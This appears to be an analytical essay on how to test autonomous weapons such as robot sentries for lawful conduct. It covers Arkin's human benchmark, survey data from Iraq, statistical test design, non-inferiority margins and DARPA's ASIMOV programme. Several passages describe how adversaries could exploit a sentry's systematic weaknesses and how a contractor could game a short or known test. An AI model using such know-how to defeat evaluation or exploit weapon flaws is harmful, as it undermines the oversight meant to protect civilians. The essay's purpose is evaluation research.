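A sound system can also fail because its environment changes. In a presentation on military AI and the law, Kwik (2026) includes the rate of change, the presence of civilians and enemy activity among the factors that affect whether a system is lawful. If an army certifies a sentry for an empty stretch of desert and refugees then camp outside the fence, the evidence behind the certificate no longer covers the situation, even though the software is the same.

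Li and colleagues measured how some changes in conditions affected the quality of nine AI models' tactical decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country or desert and 0.80 in cities. The score covers things like choice of target and timing, so it doesn't measure lawfulness alone. All nine models did worse in cities, where there are more civilians and protected buildings to consider. Performance also fell severely when the researchers removed information from the scenarios.

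A weapon's onboard computer may also require a compressed version of the model, which stores its internal numbers less precisely to save memory. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to four, its compliance with the law fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The compressed small models also met a five-second time limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. A pass by the full version in a laboratory would therefore be weak evidence of how the compressed version would behave in the weapon.

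A machine that passes may fail far more often in war, because an enemy will look for its weaknesses. Suppose a robot sentry fails in one scene out of a thousand, when someone approaches under a wet tarpaulin. In a test that samples scenes at random, its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. Once the enemy discovers this weakness, every attacker will carry a wet tarpaulin, and the failure rate for attackers could approach 100 per cent. The test accurately measured how often the weakness turns up when nobody is trying to exploit it.

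Human guards fall for tricks too, but after the first attack they can warn one another about tarpaulins that same night. Every copy of the sentry's software will keep making the mistake until somebody changes it, and the changed software will differ slightly from the version that passed the test.

Deception is especially dangerous when it exploits the behaviour the test was meant to secure. A sentry that reliably spares anyone with raised hands would do well when judged by a panel of officers. It would also let an attacker walk up to the fence with his hands raised. The law of armed conflict forbids killing by means of a false surrender, but some fighters will do it anyway. The army could make the sentry less likely to treat raised hands as a surrender, but it would then shoot some people who were really surrendering.

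## Is the human soldier the right standard?

A human guard can also misjudge a man with raised hands, especially when the guard is tired and afraid of being shot. Ronald Arkin starts from failures like this one in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He is convinced that machines can behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfectly ethical.

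Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might perform better than a human soldier. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors than a person. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of distorting new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their misconduct, which might deter some of it. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* adds that robots don't get hungry or tired, and sets the standard as performing better than "the average human soldier".

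In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin thought machines would eventually reach this standard, "but not soon and not easily". He wanted armies to use them only in narrow situations and alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

Emotions also stop people from killing, and Arkin's own sources include evidence of this. In US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have disputed these figures, but if they are roughly right, many soldiers were reluctant to shoot people they could lawfully shoot, and presumably people they could not. A machine has nothing like this reluctance unless its designers build it in.

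### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence about modern soldiers is a US Army survey from Iraq, reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), an Army team conducted it between 28 August and 3 October 2006, mainly to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. The commander in Iraq had asked the team to add battlefield ethics, which earlier surveys had not covered. The Sun Journal reported that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered the questionnaire.

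Mental Health Advisory Team V repeated the ethics questions a year later and described their format. Respondents rated five statements about the treatment of insurgents and civilians on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They said how often they or their units had done five things, including cursing civilians in their presence, needlessly destroying property and ignoring the rules of engagement. They also rated six statements about whether they would report a comrade's misconduct, and answered five yes-or-no questions about their ethics training.

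In the answers that Arkin lists, about 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants as those with low levels.

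At the news conference on the results, Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, asked people to consider the answers about torture in the context of the war. She said the troops had been seeing their friends injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. She was defending the troops, but Arkin uses the same point to argue for machines.

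The survey supports Arkin's claim that there is room for improvement, but it can't be used to set a pass mark for a weapon. It recorded whether people had ever done something during their deployment, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many times they could have done it. None of the five questions about conduct was directly about killing civilians. Some were about the respondent's unit, so several people may have reported the same incident.

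Mental Health Advisory Team V noted that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that local leaders had chosen the respondents, mostly from companies in combat brigades. The team therefore examined which soldiers were more likely to report misconduct, and did not try to estimate how common it was among all soldiers in Iraq. The 2006 team had chosen its sample in almost the same way.

Even the published figures from the same survey are inconsistent. Arkin lists 45 per cent of soldiers as not agreeing that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, which implies that 55 per cent would. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share who would report it at 44 per cent.

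Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' conduct can change quickly. They studied an infantry brigade in Iraq whose leaders gave the troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start discussions. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers surveyed reported needless damage to property. Three months afterwards, 5.0 per cent of a second sample did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

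The researchers had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just received ethics training may have been less willing to admit misconduct. Still, the result casts some doubt on Arkin's conclusion that it was unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". It also makes a fixed human benchmark harder to justify, because a weapon that performed better than this brigade's soldiers in August might have performed worse than them the following spring.

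Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured. Post-traumatic stress made no reliable difference once they took combat into account. A fair comparison would therefore have to test the weapon in places as violent as those where the soldiers served. Good behavior at a quiet desert fence would not show that a machine was better than soldiers who had spent months fighting in a city.

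### The "Arkin test"

George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, turned Arkin's comparison into a rule and named it the "Arkin test". In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (Lucas, 2013), he writes that a machine passes if its developers can show it "meeting or exceeding behavioral benchmarks set by human agents" who do similar work in similar circumstances. Under his rule, a machine that passes may lawfully work alongside soldiers or replace them. If it is also expected to reduce risk to the army's own people and comply better with the law, Lucas thinks the army is morally required to use it.

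Lucas compares the Arkin test to the Turing test, because a machine passes once its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's, "let alone better". But the original moral Turing test can penalise a machine for behaving better than a human, so the Arkin test is closer to the comparative version. The difference is that testers count breaches of the law and the rules of engagement instead of asking judges for a moral verdict. Lucas wants machines that are safe, reliable and designed to obey the law, and doesn't think armies need them to be ethical. He admits that calling the Arkin test a test of "morality" is somewhat misleading.

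The wording also makes the test easier to pass than Arkin's later standard, since Lucas requires a machine only to equal human performance, whereas Arkin wrote of outperforming it. But Lucas adds two conditions. Testers must set numerical benchmarks in advance for human performance under the conditions in which the army expects to use the machine. And an army may not leave a decision to attack with lethal force to a machine without human oversight, so even a sentry that passed the Arkin test could not make that decision alone.

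### The same weapon against different humans

"Human agents" could mean several different people. Suppose an army runs realistic exercises in which 1,000 harmless people and 1,000 attackers approach a fence, and that the following invented figures are each decision-maker's true error rates.

| Who decides | Harmless people shot, per 1,000 | Attackers missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine sentry alone | 12 | 30 |
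| Average soldier | 20 | 40 |
| Best-trained soldier | 8 | 25 |
| Military lawyer with an hour to study the footage | 2 | Too late to act |
| Average soldier and machine, who must agree before firing | 5 | 60 |

The sentry easily passes when compared with the average soldier but fails when compared with the best-trained one. It also fails against the lawyer, as does every soldier in the table. The lawyer's answers are useful for marking everyone else's decisions because they show what the law required. But Lucas's condition of similar circumstances rules out the lawyer as a comparator, because those answers don't show what anyone could have managed at the fence in four seconds.

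Compared with the soldier and machine together, the sentry would fail if the tester cared only about harmless people and pass if the tester cared only about defending the base. When both have to agree to fire, a harmless person dies only if both are wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, that would happen about once in 4,000 cases. The table uses a much higher rate, because the same bad light can fool both and because people tend to trust the machine. The pair also misses more attackers, since either partner can prevent a shot.

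This pairing is often the most relevant comparison, because an army that can build an autonomous sentry can usually build one that alerts a soldier and waits. Several of Arkin's six advantages don't require the machine to make the decision. A soldier can look through the robot's sensors, and a robot can report misconduct without firing a weapon. A remote operator is in no danger either, although Arkin points out that abuses have occurred with remotely operated drones and worries that killing from a distance can numb people to what they are doing. Testers who compare an autonomous sentry with a soldier who has only his own eyes will credit autonomy for improvements that come from the sentry's cameras.

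Another of Lucas's precepts supports the stricter comparison, because it requires armed forces to use whichever available means is expected to result in the closest compliance with the law. If the pair in the table is available and shoots fewer harmless people, beating the average soldier does not seem enough.

### Reasons to demand more

Some people would require a machine to behave better than any ordinary soldier. Allen, Varner and Zinser worried that human conduct is too far from ideal to be a good target, and the Iraq survey gives some support to that worry. Kicking a prisoner is illegal even if other soldiers do it. A pass mark based on average conduct would let the machines that replace soldiers commit violations at the same rate soldiers do now.

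An average also doesn't show who is responsible for misconduct. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, about 86 per cent of soldiers reported no needless damage to property even before the training. A commander can improve the brigade's average by disciplining or removing the others, but he can't improve a fleet of sentries this way if they all run the same software.

Because the sentries share software, comparing their average error rate with the soldiers' can be misleading. Suppose 12 in every 1,000 harmless people carry a long-handled spade, and the sentry shoots all of them and nobody else. Its error rate is lower than the soldiers'. Then planting season comes, 300 in every 1,000 carry spades, and the sentry shoots all 300. Spades would probably fool some soldiers too, but not every soldier along the fence. However, engineers who find the fault can correct it in every sentry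 at once, much faster than an army could retrain all its soldiers.

Arkin's first reason for optimism is also a reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* observes that a soldier in doubt may "rightly" have to err on the side of self-defence. Some of the average soldier's mistakes are therefore excusable, because he had two seconds to decide and might have died if he had waited. A robotic sentry that makes the same mistake to save itself has killed a person to protect equipment. But the sentry is also protecting the people inside the base, and waiting can put them at risk, so the argument justifies a stricter standard mainly where only the machine is in danger.

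Arkin replies that insisting on near-perfection could lead to more deaths. With the invented figures above, average soldiers would shoot 200 of every 10,000 harmless people who approached, and the sentry would shoot 120. An army that kept the soldiers until the sentry matched the lawyer's rate would accept 80 extra deaths for every 10,000 people in the meantime. Arkin cites Human Rights Watch's argument that armies have a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities, and he thinks there may be a similar duty to use autonomous weapons if they spare more civilians.

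This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, provided that reducing deaths matters most and the sentry really would replace average soldiers. If the army could use the soldier and machine together, only 50 people would die, so choosing the autonomous sentry would mean 70 more deaths rather than 80 fewer. The numbers also change if sentries are so cheap that the army puts them on roads and fields where it would never post a soldier. The total number of people shot could then rise even if each sentry made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

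The fairest minimum standard for an autonomous weapon is the performance of the best alternative the army could realistically use in the same place. For a sentry weapon, that alternative will often be a well-trained soldier with the same cameras and a machine that can only advise. This standard is higher than the average soldier's performance but doesn't require perfection, and it rises as soldiers' training improves.

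### Different norms for robots

All these comparisons assume that a decision is equally good whoever makes it, but people don't always judge robots and humans by the same norms. In 2015 Matthias Scheutz, who also co-wrote the main critique of the moral Turing test, worked with the psychologist Bertram Malle and several colleagues to compare these judgments directly, using a version of the trolley dilemma. An agent could do nothing and let four people die, or kill one person to save them. Some respondents read about a human agent and others about a robot.

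In two online experiments with 316 people, respondents expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person to save the others. They also blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports further evidence of this difference from three more studies, in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action and did the reverse for humans. The respondents seemed to have a mechanical-looking robot in mind, so they might judge other kinds of machine differently.

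The results changed when the dilemma concerned national security. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, found across three studies that people applied the same norms to artificial agents as to humans, though they still assigned the two different degrees of blame. Such dilemmas are closer to a weapon's work than the runaway trolley is, so it would be rash to assume that people want military robots to be more willing than soldiers to sacrifice bystanders. The difference in blame seems more robust than the difference in norms.

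Either difference is a problem for a test built on resemblance. Suppose a truck bomb is rolling towards a hut where four soldiers are asleep, the only shot that can stop it will also kill a bystander, and most human guards would hold fire. A robot sentry that holds fire resembles them, which helps it pass the original moral Turing test. But if people judge it as they judged the robot in the 2015 experiments, they will blame it for the four deaths more than they would blame a human guard. If it shoots, it does what people expect of a robot, so the judges may identify it as the machine.

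The comparative test has a similar difficulty, because judges who don't know who acted can't apply a separate norm to the robot. They will probably assume that both agents are human, as nearly all of Aharoni's judges did at first. Their verdict then shows how they would judge a person for the act, and they might change it after learning that a machine was responsible. Telling them at the start would not solve this, since Garcia and colleagues found that people tended to agree less with answers they believed a machine had written. Anonymity prevents that prejudice, but it also hides a difference that might matter morally, such as the sentry having nothing to fear.

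A test that counts breaches of the law largely avoids this problem, because the rules on distinction and proportionality are the same for a soldier and a machine. But the law often leaves choices open, such as how much extra risk to accept in order to spare a bystander. In those cases, testers have to decide whether the sentry should do what a good soldier would do or what people think a machine should do.

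## How many cases would a test need before a pass meant anything?

Whichever human serves as the comparator, testers still have to decide how many cases to use. The original pass condition makes a short test easier to pass, because under the usual one-sided 5 per cent rule, a machine fails such a test only if the judges score very highly.

Suppose officers can tell the robot sentry's decisions from a soldier's 60 per cent of the time, however many cases the test includes. The sentry fails if they get a score that people who guess would reach less than 5 per cent of the time. In a test of 20 cases, guessers get 14 or more right about 6 per cent of the time and 15 or more about 2 per cent, so the officers need 15. They will usually get about 12, and the sentry passes about 87 per cent of such tests. With 100 cases the officers need 59, and the sentry passes about 38 per cent of the time. With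 500 they need 269, and it passes about once in 500 tests.

### Failing to find a difference

The pass condition treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a statistical guide for biologists, explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. *Statistical significance and its critics*, which defends such tests, agrees that inferring "no difference" from a non-significant result would often miss real differences.

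*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test was always statistical, with many conversations and a jury instead of a single judge, so one failure shows nothing about what a machine can do. By the same reasoning, one success doesn't show what it can do either.

A well-run experiment can still produce an ambiguous pass. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants talked to a hidden partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, with a plausible range of 44 to 63 per cent, which was not reliably different from chance. They judged real humans to be human 67 per cent of the time, a statistically reliable difference from GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore passed when compared with chance, even though participants judged it human less often than they did real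 people.

Jones and Bergen knew that a study with too few participants could produce a false pass, so they also tested the old chatbot ELIZA. People took it for a human only 22 per cent of the time, reliably below chance. So the experiment could detect a very poor imitation, but it could still have missed a smaller difference.

The same arithmetic applies to the comparative test. In a test of 1,000 pairs, the machine passes if judges pick it as the less moral agent at most 526 times. The limit is 58 times in a test of 100 pairs and 14 times in a test of 20.

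Very long tests have the opposite fault, because they can fail a machine over a very small difference. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that some true difference nearly always exists and that a larger sample would probably reveal it. With 10,000 pairs, the machine fails once judges pick it 5,083 times, which is less than 51 per cent. The length of the test therefore determines how much worse than a human the machine can be and still pass, though nobody has decided how much worse would be acceptable.

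### Fixing the tolerance in advance

Medical regulators use non-inferiority testing for this problem. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes trials that compare a new drug with an established one. Before the trial, the researchers fix a margin, M, and start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least that much. The drug passes only if they can reject this assumption, which requires the whole confidence interval for how much worse it is (the range of values that fit the data) to lie below M.

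For the comparative test, an army might require that judges pick the sentry as the less moral agent in fewer than 55 per cent of pairs. The table shows the most times judges could pick the sentry with it still passing, under the original rule and this one. Both rules use a one-sided 5 per cent significance level.

| Pairs | Original rule | Must show it is below 55 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 6 |
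| 100 | 58 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 526 | 523 |
| 10,000 | 5,082 | 5,417 |

Under the original rule, a contractor who wants an easy pass should ask for a test of only 20 pairs. Adding a margin makes a short test very hard to pass, because so few pairs can't rule out a bad machine. It also keeps a long test from failing a machine for a trivial difference.

Turing predicted in 1950 that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine in his test after five minutes. Jones and Bergen note that people have used this figure as a pass mark, but they think it is arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as one.

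The FDA's margin for the heart-attack drug reteplase had a better basis. Past trials showed that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or by at least 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The evaluators required reteplase to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's, or about ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The trial ruled that out, and the FDA approved the drug.

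It is much harder to say who could set such a number for unlawful killings. The reteplase patients were already in danger and stood to gain from treatment, whereas a farmer who walks past a military fence gains nothing from the sentry. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's medicines regulator, calls for margins based partly on patients' experiences and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. An army has no obvious representatives to consult for the people its sentry might shoot. Government lawyers can't derive a permitted rate from the law, because it forbids every shooting of someone who has clearly surrendered. A legislature would have the authority to choose a rate, but few legislators would want to be responsible for it.

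The contractor and the army will have strong reasons to prefer a wide margin. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot 20 of every 1,000 harmless people who approach, and the sentry's rate is the same. For an 80 per cent chance of passing with a margin of 10 extra shootings per 1,000, the testers need about 2,400 harmless people to approach the sentry and as many to approach the soldiers. A margin of 5 requires about 9,700 for each, and a margin of 1 about 242,000. The EMA's draft warns against basing the margin on what is achievable. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, the researchers should admit that it can't show what they wanted. The draft also rejects wider margins based on *assumed* advantages in other respects, so a contractor's promise that the sentry would save soldiers' lives would not justify one.

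An army could avoid setting a tolerance by requiring proof that the machine is better than the human. If the sentry's true rate is 12 harmless people shot per 1,000 and the soldiers' is 20, testing each on about 3,000 approaches would give the sentry an 80 per cent chance of passing. This standard seems more defensible for wrongful killings, since nobody has to name an acceptable number of extra deaths. But a pass would only show that the machine is better than those soldiers, and the 12 deaths per 1,000 would still need a justification.

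### What a clean record rules out

Suppose instead that the sentry shoots nobody it shouldn't. If its true failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls this the rule of 3 and traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The planners of *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000.

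After 300 cases without a failure, the sentry could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent. If 100,000 harmless people approached such sentries in a year, the sentries would shoot 1,000 of them. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and even at that rate the sentries would shoot ten of the 100,000.

A good machine can fail this test by bad luck. A sentry that shoots one harmless person in 100,000 is ten times better than the limit, but it has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 cases. Testers could allow one failure if they decided to before the test, but they would then need about 47,000 cases to support the same limit.

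### Thirty thousand runs of one simulator

If volunteers acted out 20 approaches a day, 30,000 cases would take more than four years. A simulator could run them much faster, but the rule of three requires independent cases.

Imagine a simulator with 100 basic scenes, each run 300 times with small changes to the light or the person's clothing. If the sentry always succeeds or always fails on all 300 versions of a scene, the 30,000 runs are worth only 100 cases, and a clean record leaves a possible failure rate of 3 per cent. Real results would usually be less tightly linked. A standard correction for groups of *m* related cases is

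effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *r* measures how closely results within a group resemble one another, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *r* at only 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 970 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

Judges' answers cluster too. In *BEAGLE* (2026), a study of simulated students, 71 judges gave 12 answers each, and 450 of the 852 were right. Guessing would do at least that well about 5.3 per cent of the time, so under the usual 5 per cent threshold the result narrowly counts as no better than chance. One more correct answer would have reversed that verdict. But this calculation assumes the answers are independent. If answers from the same judge were even slightly alike (*r* = 0.05), the 852 would carry only as much information as about 550 independent ones. *BEAGLE* also reports an equivalence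 test with a stated margin, which is a sounder basis for a pass than the 5.3 per cent.

The correction can't help with a mistake that affects every run of the simulator. Suppose its programmers made every wounded person lie still. Some wounded people crawl, but none of the 30,000 runs includes one who does, so the sentry's clean record is no evidence of how it treats them. Testers could use simulators that different teams built separately, and check a sample of scenes with real people and cameras. They should also count how many different situations they have tested, because the number of runs depends mainly on computing time.

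### Ten atrocities in a thousand decisions

Suppose the sentry chooses slightly better than a soldier in 990 of 1,000 pairs, perhaps by waiting a few seconds longer, and in the other ten it shoots people who have clearly surrendered. The judges pick it as the less moral agent ten times, and it passes because failing would take 527. The test counts every pair equally, however serious the difference between the two choices.

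Scoring the severity of each decision doesn't help much. On a nine-point scale, the worst possible decision is eight steps below the best. If the sentry gains one step for each of its 990 slightly better choices and loses eight for each of its 10 atrocities, it finishes 910 steps ahead. The atrocities would cancel the small improvements only if each atrocity counted 99 times as much as a small improvement, and it's hard to see why a hundredfold improvement in patience should excuse any of them.

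Testers could instead fail the system for any grave violation, such as shooting someone who has clearly surrendered, however good its other decisions were. Unlike Allen, Varner and Zinser's strict rule about single pairs, this would still let the sentry pass if it were a little less patient than a soldier.

This rule also needs many cases. A machine that commits an atrocity in one decision out of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 cases without one, and almost no chance of completing 1,000. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly report a grave violation once in 10,000 lawful decisions, a faultless machine has only about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record over 30,000 cases, so a second group would have to investigate each report before it counted.

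Arkin's argument about saving lives applies here too. If soldiers would commit ten grave violations in 30,000 cases and the sentry commits one, failing the sentry could leave more people dead. But engineers can look for the cause of the violation, correct it and submit the new version, though the count of clean cases has to start again because the software has changed. Correcting and retesting the sentry is expensive, but deploying the failed version would put a known fault in every copy.

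### When the judges disagree

All these calculations assume that the judges' verdicts are reliable. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the principle of proportionality. They recruited legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two, and laypeople. The experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the laypeople, responded well to the relevant factors, but neither group reached reasonable agreement on the decisions.

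Some disagreement is error, and errors pull the score towards 50 per cent. Suppose the sentry really is the less moral agent in 60 per cent of pairs, but each judge picks the right agent only three times out of four. The judges will pick the sentry in about 55 per cent of pairs. In a test of 100 pairs under the original rule, these errors raise the sentry's chance of passing from 38 to about 76 per cent. To detect the difference, the testers would need roughly four times as many pairs as with perfect judges.

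Setting a margin doesn't remove this problem. Both medical regulators warn that a badly run non-inferiority trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which produces a false pass. If the sentry were truly the worse agent in 58 per cent of pairs, these judges would pick it as the worse one in about 54 per cent, so it would probably pass a test of 10,000 pairs with the limit at 55 per cent.

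Using several judges for each pair would help. If five judges are each right three times out of four and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Testers could also mix in some plainly unlawful decisions to check the judges, much as Jones and Bergen used ELIZA. If the panel misses those, its other verdicts shouldn't count.

But a majority vote doesn't settle a disagreement of principle. Suppose a strike on an ammunition truck kills five civilians. Half the officers think destroying the truck justified the deaths and the other half think the strike was a crime, so the sentry that ordered it gets half the votes against a soldier who held fire. It would get the same score if every officer thought the two decisions equally good and chose by tossing a coin. Testers need to publish how the judges split on each case along with the total, and to score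 proportionality separately from cases with only one legal answer, such as a clear surrender.

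## How do engineers and armed forces propose to test a weapon's conduct?

Engineers who test weapons usually have some access to the machine's software, and most of their proposals use it. They rarely ask a panel to compare the machine's decisions with a soldier's. Arnold and Scheutz rejected the moral Turing test and wanted to replace it with design verification, which checks how a system reaches its decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

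### Following a decision through the machine

Suppose a man near the fence lays down a rifle and the robot sentry holds fire. A panel would see only that it made the right choice. An engineer verifying the design would check four stages of that choice: whether the camera software detected a man and a rifle (perception), whether the program treated laying the rifle down as a possible surrender (assessment), whether it held fire for that reason (decision), and whether the gun stayed locked (action).

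Next she would change one fact and run the scene again. The assessment and the decision should both change if the man picks up the rifle and aims it, but neither should change if he wears a different jacket. A sentry that held fire only because it never detected the rifle would look faultless to the panel but fail this check.

The method works best when people have written the machine's rules, because the engineer can read them. A neural network instead learns millions or billions of numbers from examples, and an engineer can examine them all without discovering what the network would classify as a surrender. If a single network turned camera images directly into "fire" or "hold fire", there would be no separate assessment stage to inspect.

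Designers can avoid part of this problem by keeping a drone's vision software separate from the software that chooses what to do. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system built this way. Testers can replace the vision software with a perfect list of the objects around the drone, or with a list that contains deliberate errors. If the drone chooses badly even with the perfect list, the fault is in its reasoning. In one pair of simulated runs, the researchers changed only the order of priority among the drone's targets, and the drone took a different route. This is good evidence that the priorities controlled its choice.

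These checks show what passes between the parts of the software, but not what happens inside the vision network. If a sentry had learned to spare people in orange vests, it would report a surrender with high confidence and its log would show no fault. The engineer would find the problem only if she thought to change the vest. Researchers can partly interpret the inside of a network, but not well enough to certify a weapon that way. Design verification for neural networks therefore still consists largely of behavioural tests on smaller parts. Testing the parts is better than judging only the whole weapon, because it can catch right answers reached for the wrong reasons. It also gives armies a reason to buy weapons whose parts can be tested separately.

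Sean Welsh, who has written on programming robots to use force, proposes test-driven machine ethics, based on the common programming practice of writing tests before the program. People first agree on the right action in each of a set of cases, and engineers then revise the machine until it gets them all right. This works well for clear surrenders, because the law specifies the right action, but less well for proportionality, because experts may never agree on one. The testers would also need to keep some cases secret, since a contractor who has seen them all can build a machine that handles only those cases.

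### What ASIMOV sets out to measure

The US military has its own programme for building such tests, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Defense Department. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for ways to measure both how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. A drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert needs less judgement than one that hunts them around a market, so the same record of success in the desert would be weaker evidence of good judgement.

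The result would be an Autonomy Readiness Level (ARL), a graded score of how ready a weapon is to act lawfully and ethically in a given use. DARPA modelled it on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close an invention is to practical use. A weapon would get a separate level for each of the Defense Department's five principles for AI, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It might, for example, reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable". DARPA chose lethal weapons because it considered them the hardest case. The programme doesn't build weapons or set a formal standard, though DARPA hopes later programmes will use its work to write one.

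ASIMOV's main contribution to design verification is the "test port", a point where testers can read information from inside the weapon's software. DARPA's examples of this information include which objects the weapon has identified, whether the target is on a no-strike list, its estimate of collateral damage, and whether it could have attacked something else. Suppose a drone bombs a truck beside a clinic. Testers could use the ports to find out whether the drone never detected the clinic, detected it but had no rule protecting it, or estimated the harm to patients and attacked anyway. Engineers would repair each of these faults differently.

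A manufacturer that let no one inspect its software could not provide this information. DARPA therefore says future systems may have to be "gray box at a minimum", meaning at least partly open to inspection. That would be a useful condition in an army's contracts, whether or not the scores are adopted.

DARPA also wants to assess a weapon's ethical decisions separately from its technical performance, such as how well it recognises objects. This helps engineers find the source of a fault. But a weapon that mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle could kill him even if its ethical reasoning were flawless, so a certificate would have to cover both.

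### Grading the benchmark

DARPA set numerical targets for two 12-month phases. The targets apply to the benchmark rather than the weapon, so a benchmark could score 95 per cent even if it showed that a weapon performed very badly.

*Coverage* is the share of situations that the benchmark can measure. In DARPA's example, testers try 1,000 scenarios and the benchmark measures 800 of them accurately, so its coverage is 80 per cent. The target is 80 per cent for the first phase and 95 per cent for the second. If the remaining 5 per cent of scenarios mostly involve wounded or surrendering people, whose movements are hard to simulate, a weapon could get a high score with almost no evidence of how it treats them.

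*Repeatability* is how consistent the score stays when conditions change slightly. DARPA's example has 50 similar scenarios with minor variations, such as a missing test port or radar data in place of infrared. If 30 of them return the same score, repeatability is 60 per cent, which is below the targets of 68 per cent for the first phase and 95 per cent for the second.

DARPA gives two inconsistent definitions of repeatability. In its example, repeatability is how often the benchmark gives the same level, but in its formula, it is how often the benchmark gives the correct one. A benchmark that rated a reckless drone "responsible, level 8" in all 50 scenarios would score 100 per cent by the first definition and zero by the second. An army needs the second, but it requires somebody to know the correct level. A military lawyer could supply that for a scenario with a clear surrender, but there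 may be no agreed level for a hard question of proportionality.

DARPA also plans to measure *compactness*, or how far contractors can shrink the benchmark without losing much coverage, but the call for proposals sets no target for it. Cutting a benchmark from 100 inputs to 40 gives a compactness of 2.5. A smaller benchmark would be cheaper to run, but anyone cutting inputs should check that they aren't removing the ones that matter only in rare disasters.

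### Where the programme stands

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts. The recipients included the weapons manufacturers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, the software company Kitware, and the University of New South Wales. The university is working with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Another contractor, CoVar, is designing a system called GEARS, which Space Daily describes as a "mathematics of ethics" that represents scenarios and a commander's intent as networks of linked facts and uses them to rate each scenario's difficulty.

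If both phases ran in full from about the time of that announcement, the programme would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes the programme's aims but gives no coverage or repeatability scores. The most detailed published results come from *REBAR*. The paper doesn't name ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, several of the researchers are at Kitware, and the system uses test ports, the five principles and Autonomy Readiness Levels.

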